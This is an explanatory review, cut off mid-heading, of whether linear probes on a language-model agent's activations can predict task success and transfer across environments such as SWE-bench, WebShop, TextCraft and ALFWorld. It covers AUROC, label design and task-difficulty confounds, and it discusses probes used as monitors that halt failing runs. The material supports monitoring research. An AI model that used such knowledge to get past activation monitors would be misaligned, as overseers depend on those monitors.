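# Do probes that predict a language-model agent's task success transfer across environments?

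## What a success probe is and what it means for one to transfer

A success probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works, to estimate whether the model will succeed at its task. Researchers train the probe on recorded attempts whose outcomes they know, usually all from one setting, such as fixing bugs in Python projects or buying goods on a simulated shopping site. The probe transfers if it can still distinguish success from failure in a setting it wasn't trained on. Few studies directly test transfer between very different settings, and much of the work that reports transfer tests it between more similar ones.

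### Agents, environments and runs

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. At each step, the model writes a command or tool call, ordinary software executes it, and the model reads the output as text before writing the next one. The environment is the setting the agent acts in, with its own tasks, actions, observations and test of success. A run, also called a trajectory or episode, is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first step to outcome.

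In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. The agent opens files, edits the code, runs tests and edits again to fix what broke. The median run took 52 steps across this benchmark and a similar one. A run succeeds if the finished program passes the benchmark's test suite. The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that attempted two tasks from Django, a Python web framework, ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once.

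*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tests agents on a very different task, online shopping. Agents receive written requests in a simulated store with 1.18 million real products. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and are priced under 90 dollars. The agent types a search query, clicks on a product, picks a colour or size, may go back to compare products, and finally clicks "Buy", which ends the run. A program then scores the purchase by the share of requirements it meets, with a penalty for the wrong type of product. The sneaker request has four requirements (waterproof, soft sole, colour and price), so a pair with only the colour wrong scores three quarters. WebShop counts only a full score as success, so that run fails.

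A probe trained on the coding runs would have file listings and test output in its training data, but no product pages. In both environments, though, each run ends in success or failure.

### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector, or list of numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so the vector after any layer is the token's starting vector plus all the results added so far. Some layers also copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the end of a command can carry information about the whole run up to that point.

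An activation is the vector at one chosen layer and token. It can have anywhere from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Activations in the two models Silva and colleagues studied have 2,048 numbers.

A single run produces many activations, so researchers have to choose which to keep. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts failure in WebShop and in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game. It keeps one activation per round, taken at a single layer from the last token of the action the agent has just written. Silva and colleagues saved an activation every five tokens, for a total of 22.4 million.

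The usual probe on top of such a vector is a logistic regression:

$$p(\text{success}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $w$ is a list of weights of the same length. The product $w \cdot h$ multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. If a weight is positive, a higher value in that position raises the score for success. If it is negative, a higher value lowers the score, and if it is zero, the position has no effect. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction the activation lies. The offset $b$ shifts every score by the same amount. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts the total $z$ to a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability.

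Suppose $w$ and $h$ each had three numbers instead of 2,048, with $w = (1, -2, 0)$ and $h = (3, 1, 5)$. Then $w \cdot h = 3 - 2 + 0 = 1$. The probe gives a probability of about 0.73 if $b = 0$, and exactly 0.5 if $b = -1$, because $w \cdot h + b$ is then zero.

Training finds the $w$ and $b$ whose probabilities best fit the recorded outcomes, while the language model stays frozen. For a model with 2,048-number activations, the probe has only 2,049 numbers. Researchers want it that small because it then can't compute whether a bug fix is right. If it predicts well, the activation must already contain the relevant information in an easily readable form. The agent might not use that information to choose its actions, though, as Silva and colleagues point out about their own probes.

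The recipe varies from paper to paper. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, leave out $b$ and take the activation before the model has written any of its answer. Their tasks are single maths and coding questions, with no environment to act in. Ruan and colleagues train their probe to predict failure, which only flips the signs. A more consequential difference is that Silva and colleagues predict whether the program *as it currently stands* passes its tests, which may be false at step 20 of a run that ends well. (Earlier work used similar methods to look for "truth directions", which separate true statements from false ones.)

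Transferring a probe means applying $w$ and $b$, unchanged, to activations from a new environment. This can work only if success and failure differ along roughly the same direction in both environments.

### AUROC, counted by hand

Most of these papers grade a probe by its AUROC, often shortened to AUC. Google's machine-learning teaching page *Classification* defines AUROC as the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For a success probe, the positives are successful runs.

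Suppose a probe scores four runs. The two successes get 0.9 and 0.4, and the two failures get 0.6 and 0.2. That makes four pairs of one success and one failure:

- 0.9 against 0.6: right order
- 0.9 against 0.2: right order
- 0.4 against 0.6: wrong order
- 0.4 against 0.2: right order

The probe ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe tends to score failed runs above successful ones. This can happen to a transferred probe if the direction it learned has the opposite relationship to success in the new environment.

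AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so $b$ has no effect on it. Lowering $b$ by 2.5 in the example drops the successes to about 0.42 and 0.05 and the failures to about 0.11 and 0.02. The order is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.75. But a monitor that halts every run scoring below 0.5 would now halt all four, including both successes. A probe can therefore transfer well by AUROC and still be useless as an alarm until someone resets its threshold.

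### How far the test is from the training

"New environment" can mean a lot or very little. Roughly from near to far, a probe might face:

| Distance | What is new at test time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of known tasks | Only the attempt | Train on eight attempts at a Django bug, test on two more |
| New tasks, same environment | The task | Train on some WebShop requests, test on others |
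| New task types | The kind of job, inside the same environment | Train on household chores that involve moving objects, test on chores that involve heating them |
| New benchmark of the same kind | The whole collection of tasks | Train on one set of code repairs, test on another |
| New domain | Tasks, actions, observations and test of success | Train on coding, test on web shopping |

Papers use "generalizes" for nearly all of these cases, and "transfer" isn't much more precise. *Goal-Drift Probes* predicts failure in a simulated household called ALFWorld. Its abstract uses "generalizes" in a single sentence to cover held-out task types, freshly collected sets of runs and a separate split of the benchmark, all of them inside ALFWorld. The reported AUROC is higher for the new task types (0.99 on average) than for the fresh collections (0.88 to 0.91), so the order of the table, which roughly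 reflects how much has changed, is a poor guide to how large the drop will be.

The WebShop result that Ruan and colleagues describe as the strongest transfer comes from a probe that was also trained on WebShop runs. Their split keeps tasks separate, so the result shows transfer to new tasks in the same environment. They state that they have not tested zero-shot transfer, meaning use in a new environment without retraining on labels from it. *The cognitive companion* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.840 for a probe that monitors agents for degraded reasoning, but lists performance on held-out tasks, a nearer form of transfer, among the things not yet proven.

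Silva and colleagues go further. They trained probes on SWE-bench Verified and applied them without retraining to SWE-bench Pro, a second collection of repair tasks with three additional programming languages, and also did the reverse. Probes for whether the current program was fully or partly correct scored 0.63 to 0.78 on the other benchmark, against 0.71 to 0.84 on the benchmark they were trained on. The probes did transfer with a modest loss, though both benchmarks consist of code repair and the agents ran on the same software. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested probes across maths benchmarks, but they say they did not test transfer from maths to code. Elsewhere in their paper, "generalize" refers to different ways of sampling the model's answers, a change the table does not include.

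"Transfer" can also mean applying a probe to a different model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to later models derived from each. On two test sets, the AUROC changed by at most about 0.05. This is encouraging for anyone who has to replace a model, but it doesn't show whether a probe trained in a code repository works in a shopping environment, where the model is the same and the environment is different.

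### One representation of success, or many

The theoretical interest in transfer comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks and its developers reward the runs that succeed, making the behaviour behind them more likely. Developers can train one model this way in many environments at once. Since the reward in every environment is a number that measures how well the run went, it seems plausible that the model would learn one general representation of "this is succeeding". It seems about as plausible that it would learn a separate one for each environment, built from local cues such as a passing test or a product page that matches the request, because nothing in the reward forces the model to connect them. A probe direction learned from coding runs should still predict success in the web shop if the representation is shared, but should perform at about chance there if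 the coding and web-shop representations have nothing in common.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning makes correctness easier for a probe to detect, at least within one task. In a Stanford course project, *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a very small model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. A linear probe's AUROC rose from 0.912 before reinforcement learning to 0.982 after 100 steps. The experiment used only one kind of puzzle, so it could not show whether the same direction would predict correctness in a second environment.

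An agent's behaviour in a new environment doesn't show whether it represents success the same way there either. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. An agent trained on SearchQA, where it answers questions by searching, transferred its skill to WebShop, but an agent trained in ALFWorld kept repeating nearly identical searches and failed. The first agent could have carried over a useful search habit without representing success the same way in both environments, and the second could have represented success the same way but lacked the habit.

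Transfer matters because it bears on what goal an agent is pursuing. An agent that pursues success in general may carry that goal into settings it was never trained in, whereas one that relies on a set of local routines may not, and the two can look identical in training. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method exists for attributing goals to such systems. They combine behavioural tests with a study of internal representations in the simple case of an agent crossing a grid. A success probe that transferred between environments would be one piece of internal evidence for a general goal, although inferring such a goal from a shared representation takes further argument.

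Success probes are of practical interest because agents fail often, and a failing run can use a lot of computation before anyone knows it will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite failure rates from 41% to 86.7% across seven agent frameworks. Ruan and colleagues used their probes to stop such runs early. In their best case, this cut the text that the agents generated by 60.2%, with a target of letting 90% of the successful runs finish. But they warn that when conditions shift, an operator has to refresh the probe and its thresholds on new labelled data. Getting those labels means letting agents run to the end in the new environment, failures included, and checking every outcome. A probe that transferred could be used before any of those labels were collected.

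## Training a success probe inside one environment

Small choices researchers make when training a success probe can raise its score without making it better at recognising success. A probe whose score comes from such choices has learned little that would transfer to a second environment.

### From recorded runs to a fitted probe

The agent has to succeed and fail often enough for a classifier to learn from both. Ruan and colleagues collected 800 runs for each combination of model and environment, with eight attempts at each of 100 tasks in TextCraft and four attempts at each of 200 tasks in WebShop. Both environments score runs automatically, so nobody has to label them by hand. A low success rate can still leave too few successes to learn from. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, solved only 10 of 68 tasks in ALFWorld, even on a favourable selection, and Ruan and colleagues excluded it from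 their ALFWorld tests.

They extracted the activations after the runs by feeding the text of each run back through the model. For the last token of each action, they fitted trial probes at several layers and kept the best, which was layer 20 for Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 14 for Llama-3.2-3B and layer 28 for Qwen3-1.7B. They chose the Qwen-2.5-7B layer on separate pilot runs. For Qwen3-1.7B they compared seven layers in the main experiment, which may inflate the result slightly, because the best of seven noisy scores is usually a bit too high.

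Probing every run a quarter of the way through can inflate the measured accuracy, because the quarter mark depends on the run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends, and long runs fail at different rates from short ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this effect on a published failure predictor that uses the agent's visible actions. Its AUROC was 0.63 at the quarter mark but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that revealed about as much of the run. The final length alone scored 0.61. They therefore probe after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, whatever the run's eventual length.

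Before fitting, researchers usually standardise the activations: they subtract the average from each position and divide by its spread, so that positions with large values don't dominate. They then fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the true outcome of run $i$, so it is small when that probability is high. The term $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, and a smaller $C$ strengthens this penalty relative to the loss. Without a penalty, a probe with 2,048 weights can almost always separate the successes from the failures perfectly in 800 training runs, even if the labels were assigned by coin flip. Ruan and colleagues set $C = 1$ throughout. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tune the penalty on a further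 split of the training data, so the test runs don't influence it.

The most important safeguard is to split the data by task. If a random 80% of the TextCraft runs go into the training set instead, each test run has, on average, between five and six other attempts at the same task in that set. If the agent always fails to craft a particular item, the probe can learn to associate that item with failure and score well without learning anything about how a run is going. Such associations are easy to learn from activations. In the coding runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, a probe could identify which software repository the agent was working in with an AUROC of up to 1.00.

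Ruan and colleagues avoid this by dividing the tasks into groups and scoring each group with a probe trained on the others, so every run is scored by a probe that wasn't trained on its task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a 2026 paper on written reasoning rather than agents, similarly splits by question because activations from one chain of reasoning closely resemble each other. A probe tested this way can still learn that some kinds of task are hard, so a high score may still reflect task difficulty.

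### Control labels

Shuffling the labels is a simple way to check the whole procedure. The researcher keeps the activations, randomly reassigns the recorded outcomes among the runs, and repeats the training and testing. The AUROC should fall to about 0.5. If it stays high, information is leaking from the training set to the test set, or the scoring code has a bug.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran the shuffled-label check and another in which random noise replaced the activations, and both came out near chance. To make sure their probe could find a signal, they also inserted a feature that gave away the outcome, and the probe scored 1.000. Ruan and colleagues don't report a shuffled-label run, but their procedure gave scores near chance for one model in the early rounds of WebShop, so it doesn't automatically produce high scores.

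A different control measures how much a probe can memorise. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a study of probes for grammar. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The overview *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats selectivity as a sign of whether the representation encodes the property.

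*EVOKE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this control in ALFWorld. Its probes predict what an action will do, such as whether the agent will be holding the target object afterwards, rather than task success. On games not used in training, their accuracy was 99.1%, averaged over the two possible answers. With a fixed random label for each type of action, it was 60.5%, which gives a selectivity of 38.6 points. In separate tests, accuracy was 66.1% using activations from an untrained model of the same design, and 80.9% using word counts from the goal, history and action instead of activations. A word-count baseline is useful for any agent probe, because much of what an activation contains may also be readable from the text.

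For a success probe, the closest equivalent would be to give each task a random label. A probe tested on new tasks should then score about 0.5, because the labels it memorised in training wouldn't help. If runs of the same task appear in both the training and test sets, it could score far higher by memorising each task's label.

### Final outcomes and step values

The simplest label is the final outcome of the run, copied to every step. Ruan and colleagues use it, and it matches the practical question of whether the run will succeed. But it can label sensible steps as failures when a later mistake ruins the run. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to put a roll of paper next to a toilet. The agent heads for the toilet and sensibly searches the shelves, but then decides that the roll is in a drawer that doesn't exist, and fails.

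There are other options. Silva and colleagues label the state of the code instead, and Lugoloobi and colleagues sometimes train on how often the model solves a question, which calls for a regression on a continuous number in place of a yes-or-no classifier. Kaur and colleagues label each step by its value, meaning the average result when the agent carries on from that point. They take the method from Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, who developed it for training agents. For a run that ends at step $n$, the value of step $t$ is

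$$r_t = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} r\big(\tau_t, e^{(i)}\big) & t < n \\[2ex] r(\tau_t) & t = n \end{cases}$$

where $\tau_t$ is the run up to step $t$, each $e^{(i)}$ is a freshly sampled continuation to the end, and $r$ is the environment's final score. If the agent continues five times from step 3 and four of the attempts succeed, step 3 has a value of 0.8. The last step needs no sampling because its result is known.

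Xiong and colleagues used five continuations per step. The labels therefore take a lot of compute, since a ten-step run needs 45 continuations for its first nine steps. They are also imprecise. If the agent's true chance of success from some point is 50%, an estimate from five attempts will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. The value also depends on which agent continues the run, because a stronger agent could succeed from a point where a weaker one would fail. Before the agent's first step, the value is its success rate on that task.

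### Turning values into labels

A linear probe of the usual kind needs labels of success or failure, so Kaur and colleagues have to convert the values. A cut-off at 0.5 would do it, but they use conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with reference cases and limits how often the comparison goes wrong. They start with a calibration set of steps already classed as successful or failing. For a new step with value $r_t$, they compute two numbers:

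$$p_s = \frac{\#\{\text{successful steps with value} \le r_t\} + 1}{n_s + 1}, \qquad p_f = \frac{\#\{\text{failing steps with value} \ge r_t\} + 1}{n_f + 1}$$

Here $n_s$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of successful and failing steps in the calibration set. A low $p_s$ means the new step would be unusually bad for a successful step, and a low $p_f$ means it would be unusually good for a failing one. The step gets the label "success" if $p_s \ge 0.1$ and $p_f < 0.1$, and "failure" if $p_s < 0.1$ and $p_f \ge 0.1$.

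Suppose the calibration set has 19 successful steps and 19 failing steps, and a new step has a value of 0.8. If nine successful steps have values of 0.8 or less, $p_s = 10/20 = 0.5$. If no failing step reaches 0.8, $p_f = 1/20 = 0.05$. Only $p_f$ is below 0.1, so the new step counts as a success. If another step has a value of 0.4, with three successful steps at or below that value and four failing steps at or above it, $p_s = 4/20 = 0.2$ and $p_f = 5/20 = 0.25$. Both are above 0.1, so the step gets no label.

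This guarantees that at most 10% of successful steps are labelled "failure", and at most 10% of failed steps "success", provided that new steps resemble the calibration steps. But the guarantee depends on the calibration set having been sorted correctly in the first place, and Kaur and colleagues don't explain how they sorted it. The method also leaves ambiguous steps unlabelled, so the probes' data consists mostly of clear-cut cases.

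### Accuracy in ScienceWorld and ALFWorld

Kaur and colleagues tested these labels in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science where a task might be to find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. ScienceWorld gives partial credit for sub-goals, while ALFWorld only scores whether the agent finished the task. In each environment, they trained Llama-2-7B, an older open model, on about 60% of the expert runs and divided the rest equally between calibrating the labels and training the probes. They trained a separate probe for every layer and every step, and each probe uses the last token of the run so far.

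The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among layers 8, 16, 24 and 32. It omits step 1 because the ScienceWorld agent always answers its instructions with "OK".

| Step | ScienceWorld, in-distribution | ScienceWorld, "out-of-distribution" | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | 93–100% | 92% | 85–90% |
| 4 | 100% | 93–100% | 60–75% |
| 5 | 100% | 94% | 65–85% |
| 6 | 100% | 92% | 60–80% |
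| 7 | 83–92% | 73–80% | 60–80% |
| 8 | 91–100% | 75% | 75–90% |
| 9 | 91% | 75% | 70–80% |
| 10 | 100% | 50–100% | 75% |

Kaur and colleagues conclude that success and failure are linearly separable inside the agent. They suggest that ALFWorld scores lower because its single final reward makes the step values less precise. That could be right, but the ALFWorld accuracies probably come from very few test steps. Each one is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 test steps per column, though the paper doesn't report the counts. With 20 steps, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about ten points.

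They also don't report how many of the test steps were successes, which makes accuracy hard to interpret. They give F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted successes that are right with the share of real successes that the probe finds. The F1 scores captioned "in-distribution" fit the out-of-distribution accuracies at every step, so the captions look swapped. If they are, the probe at step 8 has an accuracy of 75% and an F1 of 0.86. A probe that called every step a success would get the same two scores if three quarters of the steps were successes. The results at early steps are more convincing, at least within ScienceWorld.

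### What the "out-of-distribution" split holds out

Kaur and colleagues describe their out-of-distribution set as 165 ScienceWorld tasks that the agent did not see in training, with new combinations of objects, new layouts or even new scientific concepts. The benchmark's standard test set is narrower. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) also divides ScienceWorld into "seen" and "unseen" tests, and its unseen test contains new variations of tasks. For example, the agent might boil water in training and have to boil lead in the test. The "seen" test is the benchmark's original development set, but even that may not be entirely familiar, because the development and test sets both include substances, animals or plants that are absent from training, according to *Sub-goal Distillation* (2024).

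Kaur and colleagues therefore probably held out new variations of known task types. This isn't certain, because they don't list the tasks, and their totals (360 seen and 165 unseen) don't match the 194 and 241 that Song and colleagues used. New variations can lower an agent's score. An agent that Song and colleagues trained by imitation, also on Llama-2-7B, averaged 67.4 points out of 100 on seen tasks and 53.0 on unseen ones. But the same benchmark, ScienceWorld, also allows a stricter test, in which whole task types are held out. *MTRouter* (2026), a study of how to choose between models during a task, trains on 13 task types, including boiling and melting, and tests on 12 others, including freezing.

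On either reading, the probe stays inside ScienceWorld. The ALFWorld results come from a second set of probes, trained on ALFWorld runs, and Kaur and colleagues don't report applying a probe from one environment to the other. (They also tried to steer the agent towards success using the same labels, with a small gain.)

### A new probe at every round

Ruan and colleagues ran a larger test with simpler labels. They ran Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B in both TextCraft and WebShop, for a total of 4,800 runs across six combinations of model and environment. For each combination, they trained a separate probe for each of the first six rounds, where a round is one action and the environment's reply. Each probe predicts whether the agent will eventually fail, using only runs still in progress at that round.

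In TextCraft, the probe can predict success almost from the start, with an AUROC after one action of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. It takes longer in WebShop, where the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B starts at 0.591, not far above chance, then reaches 0.896 at round 3 and more than 0.92 later. For Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop, the probe becomes informative only after round 2. Ruan and colleagues had to give that model stricter formatting instructions to reduce invalid actions, and they can't tell how much of its weak early signal reflects trouble with the format rather than the task.

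So the claim in their abstract that probes predict failure "from the first interaction round" fits TextCraft much better than WebShop. Each round's score covers only the runs that reach that round, and more than a third of all runs end within two rounds. Some of the rise in WebShop scores could reflect which runs remain rather than a clearer signal, although WebShop runs tend to last longer than TextCraft ones.

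The ALFWorld stress test covered 477 runs of 120 tasks for each of the two Qwen models. The AUROC was 0.815 for Qwen-2.5-7B, which succeeded in 250 runs, and 0.764 for Qwen3-1.7B, which succeeded in 106. Failure was therefore predictable in a third environment, though the AUROCs were somewhat lower than the best ones in TextCraft and WebShop.

### Activations against visible behaviour

A probe needs access to the model's internals, so it should beat a predictor that doesn't. Ruan and colleagues built such a predictor from five simple measurements: the average probability the model gave to the words of its current action, the same average over earlier rounds, the number of tokens generated, the length of the text so far, and the number of earlier rounds in which the environment returned an error message. This predictor barely beat chance in round 1 and became useful around rounds 3 and 4.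 The activation probes, in round 1, already matched or exceeded the best performance it reached in any round. Adding the five measurements to the probe did not improve it.

This shows that the activations contain information that these five measurements miss, though an outside observer might still be able to find it in the text. None of the five measurements captures what the task is or what the agent has written, whereas an activation can contain both. A predictor with access to the full text would be a much stronger baseline, and Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately made theirs easy to compute.

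Behavioural predictors sometimes beat probes. In coding runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that three measures of length beat their best activation probe at every checkpoint, by 0.03 to 0.09 AUROC with all tasks pooled. Confidence scores seem less promising. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked measures of model uncertainty through long agent runs and found them of limited use for predicting failure early, because agents often abandon one line of search for another, and a model that is unsure halfway through can still recover.

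### Stopping runs early

Ruan and colleagues' system tries to end failing runs early by checking each run after each of the first six rounds and halting it if the predicted risk of failure is above a threshold. But a run that would have succeeded must pass every check. If two checks each pass 98% of such runs but wrongly stop different ones, only 96% pass both. The researchers therefore set the six thresholds together, using separate tasks, to keep a chosen share of the successful runs.

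With a target of 90%, the six combinations saved between 24.7% and 60.2% of the generated tokens. With a target of 95%, they saved between 13.6% and 45.0%. These figures come from a version that uses both the activations and the behavioural measurements, but the probe alone did about as well. The probe's advantage over behaviour alone was largest for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, where the probe saved 41.6% at the 95% target and the five behavioural measurements saved 9.9%. In ALFWorld, the smaller model had few successes to calibrate on, and the thresholds became so cautious that it saved only 1% to 4%. Ruan and colleagues did not measure savings in time or money.

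### Why similar scores don't imply a shared direction

Ruan and colleagues fitted separate probes in TextCraft, WebShop and ALFWorld and left zero-shot transfer "untested", so good scores in all three environments don't show that the models represent success in the same way in each. As a next step, the researchers suggest holding out whole categories of task within an environment.

Probes trained in different environments can each predict success well there without having anything in common. Suppose activations have only two numbers. In the crafting game, successful runs sit at $(1, 0)$ and failed runs at $(-1, 0)$. In the shop, successes sit at $(0, 1)$ and failures at $(0, -1)$. A probe trained on the game learns the direction $(1, 0)$, a probe trained on the shop learns $(0, 1)$, and each has an AUROC of 1.0 in its own environment. But the game's probe gives every shop run a score of zero,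 so its AUROC there is 0.5. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so there are many more ways for this to happen.

Comparing the directions would take little extra work. For each model, Ruan and colleagues used the same layer in TextCraft and WebShop, so they could apply the TextCraft weights to their existing WebShop activations without running the agent again.

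## Separating task difficulty from how a run is going

A probe can learn what hard tasks look like even when the data is split by task, so that no task appears in both the training and test sets. The model reads the instructions before the agent takes its first action, so its activations carry information about the task from the start of the run. If the agent usually fails to fix bugs in one kind of code, a probe can predict failure for every run on such a bug, including the few that succeed.

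A probe's score can therefore draw on two kinds of information. A difficulty signal reflects how often the model succeeds at a task, so it is the same for every run of that task. A run-level signal reflects how a particular run is going. A probe with only a difficulty signal can help an operator decide which tasks to attempt, but it can't identify which of two attempts at the same task is about to fail.

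Difficulty here means difficulty for the model, which may differ from what people expect. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. No agent solved any of 12 tasks that need at most ten changed lines in a single file, though human annotators had estimated that each would take an hour at most. Difficulty is still fairly predictable. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor by Chris Ge and others that uses only properties of a SWE-bench Verified task that are fixed before a run starts. It reaches an AUROC of 0.841 on new tasks, which would be a respectable score for a probe.

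### Counting the pairs

Take the two Django tasks from the first section, one of which the agent solved nine times out of ten and the other only once. Now imagine a predictor that ignores the runs and uses each task's failure rate as its risk score. Every run of the first task gets 0.1 and every run of the second gets 0.9. With ten successes and ten failures in total, there are 100 pairs of one success and one failure:

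- 81 pairs match a success on the easy task with a failure on the hard one. The predictor gives the failure the higher risk, so it ranks all 81 correctly.
- 1 pair matches the only failure on the easy task with the only success on the hard one. The predictor ranks it wrongly.
- 18 pairs match two runs of the same task, nine pairs from each. Both runs have the same score, so these are ties, and a tie counts as half.

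The AUROC is $(81 + 0 + 9)/100 = 0.90$. Within either task it is exactly 0.50.

The same split works for any predictor. AUROC is an average over pairs, and any average can be divided into the averages of two groups, weighted by their sizes. If $w$ is the share of pairs whose two runs come from the same task, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}, \qquad w = \frac{\sum_t S_t F_t}{\left(\sum_t S_t\right)\left(\sum_t F_t\right)}$$

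where $S_t$ and $F_t$ are the numbers of successes and failures on task $t$. In the Django example, $w = 0.18$, $A_{\text{within}} = 0.5$ and $A_{\text{cross}} = 81/82 \approx 0.988$, which gives $0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90$ again. Tasks that the agent always solves or always fails contribute nothing to $A_{\text{within}}$, because they have no same-task pairs.

With only two tasks, $w$ is fairly large, but it shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. If every task gets the same number of attempts, $w$ is at most one divided by the number of tasks, or 0.2% for 500 tasks. In one collection of 5,000 runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, it was about 0.07%. At that weight, raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1.0 without changing how the cross-task pairs are ranked would add about 0.0003 to the pooled AUROC.

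A probe could reach a high pooled AUROC by detecting either task difficulty or how each run is going, since either would let it rank most of the cross-task pairs correctly. Difficulty alone can't explain the pooled AUROC if it exceeds what the best possible difficulty predictor could reach. Many studies record only one run per task, so $w$ is zero and there is no within-task AUROC to compute. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, derives the same decomposition for mathematical reasoning and concludes that the only remedy for such studies is to test whether the probe adds anything to a predictor that sees just the question.

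### Repeated attempts at the same tasks

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured both parts on four collections of agent runs that include repeated attempts:

- 80,036 coding runs by three Llama-3 models, using an agent framework called SWE-agent
- 67,074 coding runs by one large model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, using a similar framework called OpenHands
- 6,834 runs by 17 models on LiveClawBench, which covers ten domains, some of them outside coding
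- 10,000 runs that Silva and colleagues recorded, with ten attempts by each of two open models at each SWE-bench Verified task

In each collection, 22% to 41% of model-task combinations had both successes and failures. Within-task AUROC uses only these combinations and always compares runs by the same model.

Their main baseline is a "difficulty oracle", which scores each run by its task's failure rate, as in the Django example. For the pooled score, they leave out the run being scored so that its outcome doesn't leak into its own prediction. This lowers the oracle's pooled AUROC. In the Django example, it would drop from 0.90 to 0.81, because removing a failed run makes its task look easier, which turns all 18 ties into errors.

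The table compares predictors that use no information from the current run with predictors that use the agent's visible behaviour, such as message lengths, errors and repeated actions.

| Collection | Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| SWE-agent | Task text and repository name | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| SWE-agent | Behaviour in the first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
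| SWE-agent | Behaviour in the first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| OpenHands | Difficulty oracle | 0.974 | 0.500 |
| OpenHands | Behaviour in the first 2 to 20 turns | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
| LiveClawBench | Difficulty label and domain | 0.826 | 0.500 |
| LiveClawBench | Behaviour | 0.732–0.752 | 0.498–0.542 |

The starkest result is on OpenHands, where the predictor can't separate failing runs from successful ones on the same task at all, despite a pooled AUROC of about 0.67. On LiveClawBench, a predictor that uses only the benchmark's difficulty label and the domain has a higher pooled AUROC than the one that uses data from the run.

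Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained probes on the two open models' activations, at four layers for each early checkpoint, and these did no better. Their within-task AUROC averaged 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. After correction for the number of tests, only one Qwen probe was distinguishable from chance, with an AUROC of 0.551, and none of the Laguna probes were. The positive control described in the previous section makes it unlikely that a broken procedure explains these results.

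These results cover two models, one benchmark and the first ten turns of runs that often last 50 or more. To fit the activations in memory, the researchers dropped runs above 16,000 tokens, which left 142 of Laguna's 203 tasks with mixed outcomes. With that many tasks, the test could reliably detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but it could have missed a weaker signal, such as 0.53. The researchers therefore describe the early signal as weak rather than absent.

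They contrast their findings with the early predictions of Ruan and colleagues, whose pooled AUROC in TextCraft reached 0.86 after a single action. The two studies are compatible, since TextCraft is a different environment and the models there were much smaller. But part of that 0.86 could reflect task difficulty rather than how the run was going. Ruan and colleagues recorded repeated attempts at each task, so it would be easy to find out how much.

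### A published monitor, tested again

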